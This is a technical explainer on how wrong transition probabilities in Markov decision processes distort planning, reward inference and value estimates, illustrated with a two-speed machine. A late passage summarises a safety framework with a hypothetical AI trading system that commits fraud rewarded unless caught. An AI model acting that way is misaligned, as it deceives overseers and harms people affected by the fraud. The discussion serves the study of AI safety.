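# Inaccurate transition estimates in Markov decision processes and the behaviour they produce

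## What is a transition estimate, and how does it come to be wrong?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated decision-making in an environment that changes partly by chance. The model dates from the late 1940s and the 1950s, when operations researchers used it for problems such as how much stock to hold. In a shop, for example, the *state* is the number of units on the shelves in the morning, and the *action* is the manager's order to the supplier. Customers then buy an amount that nobody can predict, so the same order on the same stock can leave the shelves full one evening and bare another. For every state s and action a, the *transition probabilities* P(s′ | s, a) give the probability that the next state will be s′. The *reward* is the day's profit. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action,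 not on earlier history.

A *policy* assigns an action to each state. The usual way to compare policies is by their *value*, which is the expected sum of rewards from a given starting state, with later rewards weighted less. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is called the *effective horizon* because it is roughly the number of future steps that count. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives another interpretation, in which 1 − γ is the chance at each step that the process ends and earns nothing more. With γ = 0.95, that chance is 5%.

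Values obey a recursion. Under a policy π, a state is worth the reward of the next step plus the discounted worth of wherever that step leads, averaged over the possible next states s′:

V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · [r(s, π(s), s′) + γV(s′)]

Replacing π(s) with the best available action gives the Bellman equation, whose solution is the highest value any policy can achieve. If there are finitely many states and actions, a single policy achieves this value from every starting state, without memory or randomisation. Standard algorithms find this policy efficiently, but they all require P or a substitute for it.

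### A machine with two speeds

We will use a small example throughout. A machine either works or is broken. When it runs fast, it earns 1 per step but has probability p of breaking permanently at each step. When it runs slowly, it earns 0.8 per step and never breaks. A broken machine earns nothing. The discount factor γ is 0.95.

Slow running has a value of 0.8 × 20 = 16. Fast running earns 1, and the machine then survives with probability 1 − p, so its value satisfies V = 1 + 0.95(1 − p)V, which gives V = 1/(0.05 + 0.95p). The two speeds are equally good when p is 1/76, or about 0.013, and slow running is better when p is higher. The threshold is low because one fast step earns 0.2 more than a slow one but risks a working machine whose discounted future value is 0.95 × 16 = 15.2.

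Suppose the true p is 0.05. Fast running is then worth 10.26, and the right policy is to run slowly. Anyone who knows p can easily work this out, but p usually has to be estimated because it can't be read off the machine.

### Estimating by counting

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) write in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a core assumption of MDPs is that the transition probabilities are known exactly, and that this assumption often fails in practice. The planner, the person or program that computes the policy, then has to use a *transition estimate*, P̂, taken from data, experts or a simulator. The true transition function, P, still governs what happens.

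Two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse here. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them using the example of a car. Pressing the accelerator twice with the same force will not produce exactly the same speed, because of many small effects that nobody can track. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness that P itself describes. If the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, that uncertainty is *epistemic* because it comes from a lack of knowledge, and weighing the car would remove it. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) makes the same distinction with a coin. More flips improve the estimate of the coin's bias but do not make the next flip any more predictable.

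An MDP fully accounts for uncertainty about which outcome will occur, since a value is already an average over the possible outcomes, but it does not represent uncertainty about the transition probabilities themselves. An operator who knows that the probability of a breakdown, p, is 0.05 can choose the better speed without knowing whether the machine will break today, but one who cannot tell whether p is 0.05 or 0.01 may choose the wrong speed.

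The commonest way to get P̂ is to count. Of all the times that someone took action a in state s, take the fraction that led to s′:

P̂(s′ | s, a) = (moves from s to s′ under a) / (all trials of a in s)

This is the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of probabilities that makes the recorded data most likely. The planner can treat P̂ as if it were P and compute the best policy for P̂, called the *plug-in policy*. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, call this the plug-in approach and describe it as arguably the simplest algorithm for the problem. Grand-Clément finds the approach natural but warns that a policy that does well under P̂ may not do well under other transition probabilities, even close ones.

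A transition estimate can be wrong, for example, when it is based on twenty trial steps with a machine at the fast setting. If the machine breaks, the operator repairs or replaces it and continues the trials.

| Failures in 20 trials | Probability | p̂ | Fast running appears worth | Plug-in policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.358 | 0 | 20 | fast | 5.74 |
| 1 | 0.377 | 0.05 | 10.26 | slow | 0 |
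| 2 | 0.189 | 0.10 | 6.90 | slow | 0 |
| 3 or more | 0.075 | 0.15 or more | 5.19 or less | slow | 0 |

The trials show no failures with probability 0.36. The planner then assumes the machine can't break at full speed and expects a return of 20, but gets 10.26, when running slowly would have brought 16. If the trials show two failures, the estimate is 0.10, which is just as far from the true probability, but the planner loses no return because p̂ stays above the threshold of 0.013.

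Real cases work the same way on a larger scale. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) counted transitions in the hospital records of about 17,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They sorted the patients' conditions into 716 states and the treatments into 25 actions, each combining a dose of fluids with a dose of drugs that raise blood pressure. Each step lasts four hours. Survival earns a reward of 1 and death earns 0, with no discounting, so a policy's value is the probability that the patient lives. They built the model to test reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn policies from rewards, and they warn against drawing medical conclusions from it.

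For that purpose, P̂ can stand in for P. The difference between them matters once somebody wants to learn about patients. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) ran treatment policies on ICU-Sepsis through a model checker, a program that computes the exact probability of an event in a model, and presents this as firmer than a statistical estimate of a policy's value. The probabilities are exact for the table of counts, but how well they apply to a hospital ward depends on how close the table is to P, which cannot be determined by checking inside the model.

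### Where the errors come from

The zero in the machine example is a sampling error: a rare event failed to turn up in a short run. Sixty trials would cut the chance of seeing no failure from 0.36 to about 0.05. Large data sets can have the same problem because there is more to estimate. Patients in the sepsis records stayed for about 13 steps on average, which makes some 226,000 transitions. There are 716 × 25 = 17,900 state-action pairs, so each has fewer than 13 transitions on average, and doctors use some treatments less often than others. Choudhary and colleagues therefore allow a treatment in a state only if the records contain it there more than 20 times. When they lowered this threshold to 5, the value used in the 2018 study by Komorowski and colleagues on which ICU-Sepsis builds, the highest survival rate achievable in the model rose from 0.88 to 0.96. The survival rate among the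 actual patients was 0.77. They conjecture that the policy relied on rare treatments that had happened to turn out well.

Sampling error also biases the estimated values, even when the estimated probabilities are correct on average. Over all possible runs of twenty trials, p̂ averages exactly 0.05, but the value of fast running computed from p̂ averages about 12.7, when the true value is 10.26. This happens because the computed value rises far more steeply as p̂ falls below 0.05 than it drops as p̂ rises above 0.05. *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes such a bias for value estimates in general, and the bias vanishes as the number of samples per state grows.

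For an action that nobody has tried, the fraction is 0/0, and something other than data has to fill the gap. Suppose a factory has only run its machine slowly. Software that assumes fast running never causes a failure will recommend it, while software that assumes even odds of failure will not, though neither assumption comes from data on fast running. In ICU-Sepsis, a treatment with too few recorded uses to meet the threshold is assigned the average transition probabilities of the treatments that meet it. This keeps the software running, but Choudhary and colleagues do not present it as a guess at what the treatment would do. Zurek and Chen avoid the problem by assuming a simulator that supplies n independent samples for every state-action pair, but a hospital cannot assign treatments to patients in order to collect such samples.

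More trials fix both of these problems, if someone can run them, but they don't correct a fault in how the model represents the world.

One such fault comes from merging states. Records usually hold more detail than a table can use, so the modeller groups similar situations. ICU-Sepsis reduces 47 measurements of each patient to a single cluster number, and all patients in a cluster share one set of probabilities, including any who are in much greater danger than the rest. Suppose that the machine's bearings are cool half the time and hot half the time, at random from step to step, and that a fast step breaks the machine with probability 0.01 when they are cool and 0.09 when they are hot. In a model with the single state "working", the estimate will settle at 0.05, and the best plan under that model is to run slowly. The true best plan, worth 16.44, is to run fast when the bearings are cool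 and slowly when they are hot, which a model without temperature cannot represent.

That loss is small, but it becomes serious if the operators who produced the data could feel the machine's heat but didn't record it. Suppose they ran the machine fast only when it was cool. Their log shows one breakdown per hundred fast steps, and p̂ settles at 0.01 however long the log grows. Fast running now appears to be worth 16.81, so the planner, which can't observe the temperature, runs the machine fast all the time and gets 10.26.

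Statisticians call a hidden cause of this kind a *confounder*, since it affects both the choice of action and the outcome. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, write out what counting then converges to. With z for the hidden condition, it is

Σ P(s′ | s, z, a) · P(z | s, a), summed over z

The first factor is a property of the system. The second is the share of the recorded trials of a in s made under condition z, and it depends on who chose the actions and what they knew. If operators of the same machine chose the speed by tossing a coin, the estimate would rise from 0.01 to 0.05. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos give the example of medical records in which the doctor judged severity by unrecorded signs. The recorded treatment and the patient's recovery both reflect that judgement.

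Confounding can make one action look worse than another even when it is better under every condition. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (Linial, Tennenholtz and Shalit, 2024) gives an example. In good conditions, which hold two times in three, action A succeeds with probability 1/2 and action B with probability 1/3. In bad conditions, the probabilities are 1/4 and 1/6. The person who generated the data took A only in bad conditions and B only in good ones. The records therefore show a success rate of 1/4 for A and 1/3 for B, and a planner who trusts them picks B. But A would succeed 5 times in 12 if it were always taken, and B only 5 times in 18. The example is stated in terms of rewards, but it also applies to transitions if "success" is the next state. Linial and colleagues stress that a missing fact causes this error only when it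 influenced the recorded choices. If the original decision-maker could not see the fact either, its absence makes the outcome look more random but does not bias the comparison.

Planning requires the probability of the next state when someone sets the action from outside, regardless of the hidden condition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls these probabilities interventional, distinguishes them from the observational probabilities that counting produces, and states that the Bellman equation requires the interventional ones. The shop with its stockroom can have this problem too. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the manager's errors and uncertainty about customers' demand among the possible confounders in a retail inventory.

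When P̂ comes from a simulator, it can be wrong for a different reason. The simulator's equations are fixed except for a few adjustable numbers, and the true P may match no setting of those numbers. Linial and colleagues mention diabetes simulators that may not capture how the body reacts to exercise. In one of their benchmarks, they deliberately introduced an error by training a simulated running robot under gravity of 19.6 metres per second squared instead of 9.81. If an engineer could tune only the friction in that simulator, fitting it to recorded movements would yield whatever friction best offset the wrong gravity. The simulator might then match those movements but get a jump wrong. Running more simulated steps would not correct the error, because every step would use the wrong gravity.

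An estimate can also be wrong because the system has changed since the data were collected. The database behind ICU-Sepsis covers patients from 2001 to 2012, and Choudhary and colleagues caution that policies learned from it may do worse if standards of treatment change. Similarly, a log of ten thousand fast steps from the machine's first year, when p was 0.01, would give a very precise estimate, but that estimate would be too low if wear has since raised p to 0.05. Twenty trials from last week would be a better guide, even though the danger would not show up in about one in three such samples.

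## Why is the true transition function usually treated as fixed?

Most work on MDPs treats the transition function P as fixed, which combines two separate assumptions. The first is that P is a property of the world, unlike the reward, which the designer writes and can rewrite. The second is that P stays the same over time and under every policy. Either assumption can fail without the other. A machine that breaks with probability 0.01 in its first year and 0.05 once it has worn has no single breakdown probability to estimate, so it violates the second assumption, although nobody chose the change. An engineer who replaces the machine's bearings violates the first by choosing a new breakdown probability, which may then stay constant for years.

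### The world supplies P and the designer supplies the reward

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a study of planning with inaccurate transition estimates, defines an *environment* as an MDP without its reward and a *task* as an MDP without its transition probabilities. For example, one machine can be used for several tasks, such as maximising output or minimising noise, and the same task can arise on machines that break at different rates. A researcher can test whether a reward captures what its author wanted by holding the environment constant and comparing rewards, or test whether a transition estimate is good enough by holding the task constant and comparing transition functions.

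In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a reason for treating the transition function P and the reward differently. A designer may lack knowledge of the world, which they call empirical uncertainty, or may have the knowledge but not yet have written it out as a program, which they call specification uncertainty. Uncertainty about P can be of either kind. Uncertainty about the reward is only of the second kind, because they assume that people could write down their own preferences given enough time. On this view, a designer can correct a reward by thinking harder, but cannot learn how often a machine breaks that way.

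The separation between goals and facts is imperfect, because rewards can also depend on facts about the world. A shop's profit, for example, depends on what its suppliers charge, which the manager has to find out. Modellers can usually handle this by including the price in the state, so that the reward function only has to define what counts as success.

There is also a mathematical reason to vary the reward and keep P fixed. A policy's value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward times the policy's discounted number of visits. The visits depend on P but not on the reward. At p = 0.05, fast running achieves 10.26 discounted working steps, so its value is 10.26 at a reward of 1 per step and twice that at a reward of 2. Halving p raises the value only to 13.56 at a reward of 1, because the number of discounted working steps is 1/(0.05 + 0.95p). *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*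 gives this difference as one reason why theorems about rewards do not carry over to transitions. Another is that a reward can be any finite number, whereas probabilities cannot be negative and must sum to 1.

Holding the transition function P constant isolates the effect of the reward. A policy's expected state visits are the same whichever reward the researcher uses to score it, so if two rewards rank two policies differently, the difference is due to the rewards alone.

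From the planner's point of view, P covers the behaviour of everyone else as well as machinery. Marklund and colleagues add to the usual MDP a set of transition probabilities for what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and in their examples people then carry on with their own activities. Anyone who treats P as fixed therefore assumes that other people will not change what they do.

### What a constant P makes possible

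Researchers often assume a fixed transition function in a single line. *General agents contain world models* (2025), for example, begins its main proof by assuming that the environment is finite, has no reward, and is stationary, meaning that its transition probabilities are the same at every step.

If the transition function P is fixed, all trials of an action in a given state are draws from the same distribution. The observed transition frequencies then approach P as trials accumulate, provided that no hidden condition influenced the choice of action. The best policy does not depend on the date, since a working machine poses the same problem today as it will next year. The estimate P̂ can also be compared with a single correct P. If the plug-in policy does badly, the planner can attribute the loss to the difference between P̂ and P and try to reduce that difference with better data.

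None of these advantages apply to the worn machine. If the operator's log contains equal numbers of fast steps from the first year, when p was 0.01, and the second, when it was 0.05, p̂ settles at 0.03, which was never the machine's probability of breaking. A different mix of years would have given a different estimate. The best policy is to run fast in the first year and slowly in the second, but a policy that depends only on whether the machine works can't make that switch.

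Adding the machine's age to the state makes P constant again, because the chance of a breakdown at a given age does not change. But a single machine passes through each age only once, so the operator needs records from many similar machines or an assumption about how p grows with age. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, point to another line of work that lets P change but limits how often or how far. Some limit is necessary because past data would not help predict the future if P could change arbitrarily from one day to the next. Detecting a change in P is a further problem. If a method assumes that an adversary chooses P, its designer must also specify whether the adversary chooses once or again at each step.

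### When people respond to the policy

Wear does not depend on what the planner intends, but people respond to policies. Economists have known the problem this causes since 1976 as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* summarises it, a policy rule derived from an estimated model can fail when people adapt to the rule.

Suppose that mechanics have time to service the machine while it runs slowly, and an occasional fast trial breaks it with probability 0.01. If it runs fast all day, they fall behind and p rises to 0.05. A planner with data from the slow period computes a value of 16.81 for fast running, switches to it and gets 10.26. The estimate was correct for the slow period, and more data from that period would not have changed it. If the planner collects new data and plans again, p̂ will be 0.05 and it will go back to running the machine slowly.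 The mechanics then catch up, p̂ falls to 0.01, and the cycle repeats.

Mandal and colleagues built a theory for such cases, which they call *performative* reinforcement learning. They give the examples of recommender systems, which change how users behave, and self-driving cars, which may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. In their framework, both the transition function and the reward depend on the policy π that the decision-maker adopts. Writing P_π for the transition function that π brings about, they distinguish two aims:

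- A policy is *performatively optimal* if no other policy earns more when each one is scored in the environment that it brings about itself.
- A policy π is *performatively stable* if it is the best policy for P_π, so that a planner who has adopted it and collected new data has no reason to change.

In an ordinary MDP, a stable policy is also optimal, but the two can differ when the policy affects the transitions. Suppose instead that the mechanics service the machine carefully only when it runs fast all the time, so that p is 0.01 under constant fast running and 0.05 otherwise. Slow running is stable, because p is still 0.05 in fast trials during the slow period, and slow running is better at that value. Constant fast running is also stable, and it is worth 16.81, compared with 16 for slow running. A planner that starts with slow running will never discover this, however carefully it estimates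 p. Mandal and colleagues make the same point with a one-state example in which the policy affects the reward instead of the transitions.

Their main theorem concerns repeated retraining, in which the planner adopts a policy, lets the environment respond and plans again. They show that this converges to a stable solution if the environment responds smoothly and the planner subtracts a penalty from its objective. The penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared visit counts, which discourages the planner from concentrating on a few states and actions. With S states, the theorem requires

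λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly the rewards and transitions react to a change in visits. The fourth power makes this very demanding over long horizons. For a machine with two states, γ = 0.95, ε_r = 0 and ε_p = 0.01, λ has to exceed 540,000, although the total reward can't be more than 20. Such a penalty would swamp the reward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and their experiments in a small grid world examine how convergence depends on the strength of the penalty.

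Later papers change parts of this setup. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the new transition function depend on the previous one as well as on the policy, as it would if the mechanics took weeks to fall behind. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) handles state spaces too large to list. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that all the earlier methods find stable policies that are suboptimal, and aims to find the optimal one.

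All of these models still assume a fixed rule for how the environment responds to the policy. This keeps the problem learnable, but it changes which data are useful. To learn how the mechanics react to fast running, a planner has to run the machine fast for long enough that they react, and even a million more steps under the old policy would not help.

### When the designer can change the environment

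The assumption that nobody can choose P also has exceptions. *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) considers systems in which somebody can adjust the environment, and proposes an algorithm that improves the policy and the environment's settings together. It contrasts these with systems whose transition probabilities are imprecise or change over time, where P is not constant but nobody can choose it.

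The two choices have to be made together because the value of each depends on the other. Suppose an engineer can fit better bearings to the machine with p = 0.05. Bearings that reduce p to 0.02 raise the value of running fast from 10.26 to 14.49, which gains nothing because running slowly is already worth 16. Bearings that reduce p to 0.01 make running fast worth 16.81, so they are worth buying for less than 0.81, as long as the operator then switches to running fast. An engineer who assumed the machine would keep running slowly would not buy them.

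The person who designs the environment may also want something different from the person who acts in it. *Learning to Design Games* (2017) gives the environment adjustable transition probabilities and its own objective, which can be any function of what the agent does. When someone has designed P, a bad result may be due to the design rather than the estimate or the reward, since the designer could have built a safer environment.

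In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner chooses, round by round, the transition function under which an expert demonstrates the task. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means trying to infer a person's reward from their behaviour, and changing the transition function can help distinguish between possible rewards. For example, an operator who runs a fragile machine slowly may be afraid of breaking it or may dislike the noise. Watching the same operator on a machine that cannot break would help show which explanation is right.

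### Learning a reward with the wrong transition function

More often the learner has no such choice and must assume a transition function to interpret what it sees. Suppose a program watches an operator who knows that p is 0.05 and therefore runs the machine slowly. The program wrongly assumes that the machine never breaks. Under that assumption fast running would earn 20, so the program can explain the operator's choice only if a slow step is worth at least 1 to the operator. It concludes that the operator likes slow running for its own sake. If it later controls a machine that really cannot break, it will run that one slowly too and earn the operator 16 instead of 20.

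An inverse reinforcement learning program infers a person's reward from their behaviour, so it needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the person's actions follow from their reward. The usual models assume that people always act optimally, that they choose better actions more often than worse ones, or that they trade some reward for randomness. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that under all three, a program with the wrong transition function isn't guaranteed to learn a reward with the right optimal policies. A behavioural model might avoid this problem only if behaviour depends on features of the reward that don't affect how the reward ranks policies.

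The proof uses rewards that depend on how a step turns out. Suppose the program assumes p = 0.01 when the true figure is 0.05. It infers from the operator's slow running that a slow step is worth 0.85, which makes slow running worth 17. The table shows two rewards for a fast step that fit the operator's behaviour equally well.

| Inferred reward for a fast step | Value of fast running at the assumed p = 0.01 | Value of fast running at the true p = 0.05 | Best speed at the true p |
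|---|---|---|---|
| 1, whatever happens | 16.81 | 10.26 | slow |
| 0 if the machine survives, 100 if it breaks | 16.81 | 51.28 | fast |

Both rewards average 1 per fast step at the assumed p, so the program has no evidence for choosing one over the other. But the second reward averages 5 at the true p, and a planner using that reward would run the machine fast until it broke.

A sensibly designed program would choose the simpler reward, and the theorem does not imply that it would choose badly. Skalse and Abate also noted that their result was about getting *exactly* the right optimal policies. They wrote that the learned reward would presumably lead to similar policies if the assumed transition function was close to the true one, but they left the question for later work.

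Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a more pessimistic result in their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured how far apart two rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are almost unrelated, as nearly all pairs are. They proved that a program that infers a reward using a wrong transition function cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 from the true reward, however small the error, so in the worst case it does no better than picking a reward at random.

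A robot on a grid illustrates the mechanism. On a dry floor, the robot moves as commanded. On a slippery one, a command to go right sends it right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other commands work similarly. Two rewards can be identical on the slippery floor, both averaging 1 for the command "right" and −1 for "left", yet opposites on the dry floor. For instance, one might give 1 for each of the three rightward moves, while the other gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1.

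In the machine example, a tiny error can do the same damage, but only with a bizarre reward in which huge gains and losses almost cancel. Suppose that the program assumes p = 0.049 when the truth is 0.05, and correctly infers that a slow step is worth 0.8. It could still attribute to the operator a reward of −48 for each fast step that the machine survives and +952 for a breakdown. This reward averages 1 at the assumed p, which is consistent with the operator running the machine slowly. At the true p it averages 2, which is enough to make fast running look better, so an error of 0.001 reverses the recommendation.

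Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case and that a single such counterexample defeats a guarantee. Excluding some rewards in advance might avoid the problem, but only if the true reward is among those that remain. There is also some evidence that accuracy helps in practice. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) report that experiments by Chan and colleagues found large errors in the inferred reward when the model of human behaviour was wrong, and smaller errors as that model improved. They also mention an algorithm by Viano and colleagues designed specifically to handle wrong transition functions. Not every wrong setting is harmful, however, since the 2023 paper shows that a program can misjudge how consistently a person picks the better action and still recover the right ranking of policies.

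### A bad reward that comes from a wrong belief

People who write rewards by hand also rely on a transition estimate in their heads. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts from this observation. It describes a person who expects, for example, that a robot will reach one place and avoid another, and who writes a reward that would meet those expectations if the robot's actions worked as the person believes. The paper calls the reward misspecified if the best policy in the robot's real environment violates any of those expectations.

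Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who mixes up the switches will reward the robot for pressing the one that leads to the unsafe state. They conclude that there may be no "true" reward to recover, because no reward both looks correct to the supervisor and sends the robot to the safe state. They argue that this rules out inverse reward design, a method that treats the written reward as evidence about the intended reward and looks for a single reward that fits both the situation the designer had in mind and the real one.

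The example depends on Mechergui and Sreedharan attaching rewards to actions taken in states. The robot cannot act once it has reached an end state, so a reward can only favour one switch or the other. If the supervisor could reward arrival in the safe state, the same reward would work whichever switch led there. False beliefs about P are thus less of a problem when rewards are for outcomes than when they are for actions, but Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that people may still leave out bad outcomes they believe to be impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table.

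Their remedy is to infer the person's expectations from the reward they wrote. The algorithm takes that reward and the person's beliefs about the environment, and computes which states every optimal policy would visit under those beliefs and which states none would. The person may have wanted the robot to reach the first set of states and avoid the second. The algorithm then searches for a policy that meets all of these expectations in the real environment. If there is none, it asks the person about the states that cause the conflict.

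Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the new method on five kinds of grid world, with up to 144 squares, in which the simulated person was wrong about, for instance, the position of obstacles. The method required between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, and by design its policies never violated an expectation. Policies from a simplified version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The tests favoured the new method because it was given the simulated person's exact beliefs and correct answers to all its questions. With a real user, it would need an estimate of those beliefs, and that estimate could be wrong.

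### Telling a wrong model from a wrong goal

A planner that runs the machine fast when it should run it slowly may have the wrong transition function or the wrong reward. Suppose that one planner has the right reward but an estimate of p̂ = 0. Another has the correct value, p = 0.05, but its reward for a fast step is 2 instead of 1, so fast running scores 20.5 and slow running 16. Both planners run the machine fast, so their behaviour alone doesn't show which error each has. Inverse reinforcement learning faces this ambiguity. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves more generally that whenever a wrong transition function reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward would have reversed it too.

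Telling a false transition estimate from an inflated reward takes evidence beyond behaviour. One check is to look at what each planner predicted. The planner with the false estimate predicted no breakdowns, whereas the one with the inflated reward predicted a breakdown in one fast step out of twenty and still ran the machine fast. Another check is to give both planners the true p and let them plan again, in which case only the one with the false estimate slows the machine down. Both checks require a transition estimate that engineers can read or replace, and a system that learned its policy directly from experience may not contain one.

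Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches highly skilled people across a wide range of tasks). They call it *misalignment* when an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and a *mistake* when the system does not know that its outputs will cause such harm. In their example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and causes a power cut. In MDP terms, the agent underestimates the probability that the line will burn out.

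The classification matters because the remedies differ. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend more capable systems, checking that actions are safe before the system takes them, gradual deployment, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. For misalignment, they propose better oversight during training, and monitoring and restricted access in case the training fails. Treating one problem as the other can make things worse. A more accurate P̂ corrects the planner that believed the machine was unbreakable, but it helps a planner with a wrong goal pursue that goal more effectively.

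Their broad definition of "knowing" makes the distinction less clear. They count harm as misalignment if it has an *intrinsic* reason, one in the system or its training process, such as faulty training data or false beliefs. An *extrinsic* reason lies in surroundings the system was not told about, as when it jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral. They describe a stock-trading system that was rewarded for profitable fraud and penalized only when caught, and that might come to "honestly believe" its trades are legitimate. They class this as misalignment even though the system holds a false belief.

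An ordinary estimation error can be both intrinsic and extrinsic. In the log where operators had run the machine fast only when it was cool, p̂ came out too low. This error is intrinsic because the training data was at fault, but it is also extrinsic because the planner had no information about the machine's temperature. Shah and colleagues allow for such cases by stating that their categories are neither exclusive nor exhaustive.

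They leave mistakes out of their plan because they think mistakes are much less likely than misalignment or misuse to cause severe harm. They argue that testing and other standard safety engineering already make severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work as well for AI. The comparison with humans is weaker for a planner that searches many policies for the one with the highest estimated value, because such a search favours policies whose value is overestimated.

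## How does a small error in the probabilities become a large error in value?

Estimating the machine's breakdown probability as 0 instead of 0.05 raises the computed value of fast running from 10.26 to 20. The value nearly doubles because the same error enters the calculation at every future step. The standard bound on this effect is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It compares a policy's value under P with its value under P̂.

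### The simulation lemma

In the lemma, the error in a state is the *L1 distance* between the true and estimated probabilities, which is the sum of their absolute differences over all next states. For fast running this is |0.95 − 1| + |0.05 − 0| = 0.1. Half the L1 distance is the amount of probability that the estimate assigns to the wrong next states. Suppose the distance is at most ε in every state, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the planner knows the rewards.

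Let V be the policy's value under P and V̂ its value under P̂. The immediate rewards cancel when one value is subtracted from the other, so at any state s

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ P(s′)V(s′) − γ Σ P̂(s′)V̂(s′)

where P(s′) is short for P(s′ | s, π(s)). Adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′)V(s′) splits the difference in two:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first sum is the error from this step, and the second is the error from all later steps. To bound the first, note that every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Subtracting the midpoint of that range from V changes nothing, since P and P̂ both sum to 1, and it leaves numbers no larger than 1/(2(1 − γ)) in size. The first sum is therefore at most γε/(2(1 − γ)). If D is the largest value error at any state, the second sum is at most γD. So D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, which rearranges to

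D ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

The bound on the value error includes the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), twice. Each unit of misplaced probability can change the estimated value by up to 1/(1 − γ), the most a whole future can be worth. The planner also repeats the error at each of the roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps that count. Doubling the effective horizon therefore roughly quadruples the bound.

For the machine, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 0.095/0.005 = 19. The bound is correct but nearly useless, because no policy can be worth more than 20. The actual error is 9.74.

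### Why the bound overcounts

The bound is too high because it counts more probability than exists. The bound, γε/(2(1 − γ)²), equals the sum of γᵗ · tε/2 over all steps t, which amounts to assuming that after t steps, a fraction tε/2 of the probability is in the wrong states. With ε = 0.1, that fraction is 1 after 20 steps and 1.5 after 30. Lobel and Parr point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the overestimate becomes especially large when ε exceeds 1 − γ, as it does here.

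They replace the running total with the *overlap* of two distributions, which is the sum over states of the smaller of the two probabilities. The overlap equals 1 minus half the L1 distance between the distributions. The overlap between P and P̂ is 0.95 for one fast step.

Suppose the policy starts from the same state under P and under P̂, so the overlap is 1. At the next step, the two sets of transition probabilities agree on at least 1 − ε/2 of the probability, and the overlap is at least that large. The same reasoning applies to whatever overlap remains at each later step, so after t steps it is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ. This shrinks towards zero but can't go below it. The overlapping part earns the same reward under both transition functions, and the rest can differ by at most 1 per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives

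|V − V̂| ≤ Σ γᵗ [1 − (1 − ε/2)ᵗ] = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

For the machine, this bound is 20 − 10.26 = 9.74, which equals the actual error. Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound holds in general by constructing a two-state process equivalent to the machine running fast. The first state gives a reward of 1 per step and the second gives none. Under one transition function the process stays in the first state forever, and under the other it moves to the second with probability ε/2 at each step.

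A breakdown acts like extra discounting, since it is one more way for the process to end. The chance of ending rises from 5% to 9.75% per step, so the value falls from 1/0.05 = 20 to 1/0.0975 ≈ 10.3. A five-point error is serious because the chance of ending was only 5% to begin with. The table shows what happens at other discount factors when p̂ is 0 and p is 0.05.

| γ | Highest possible value | Old bound | Tight bound and actual error | True value of slow running | True value of fast running | Loss from choosing fast |
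|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.10 | 8 | 6.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 9.74 | 16 | 10.26 | 5.74 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 495 | 83.19 | 80 | 16.81 | 63.19 |

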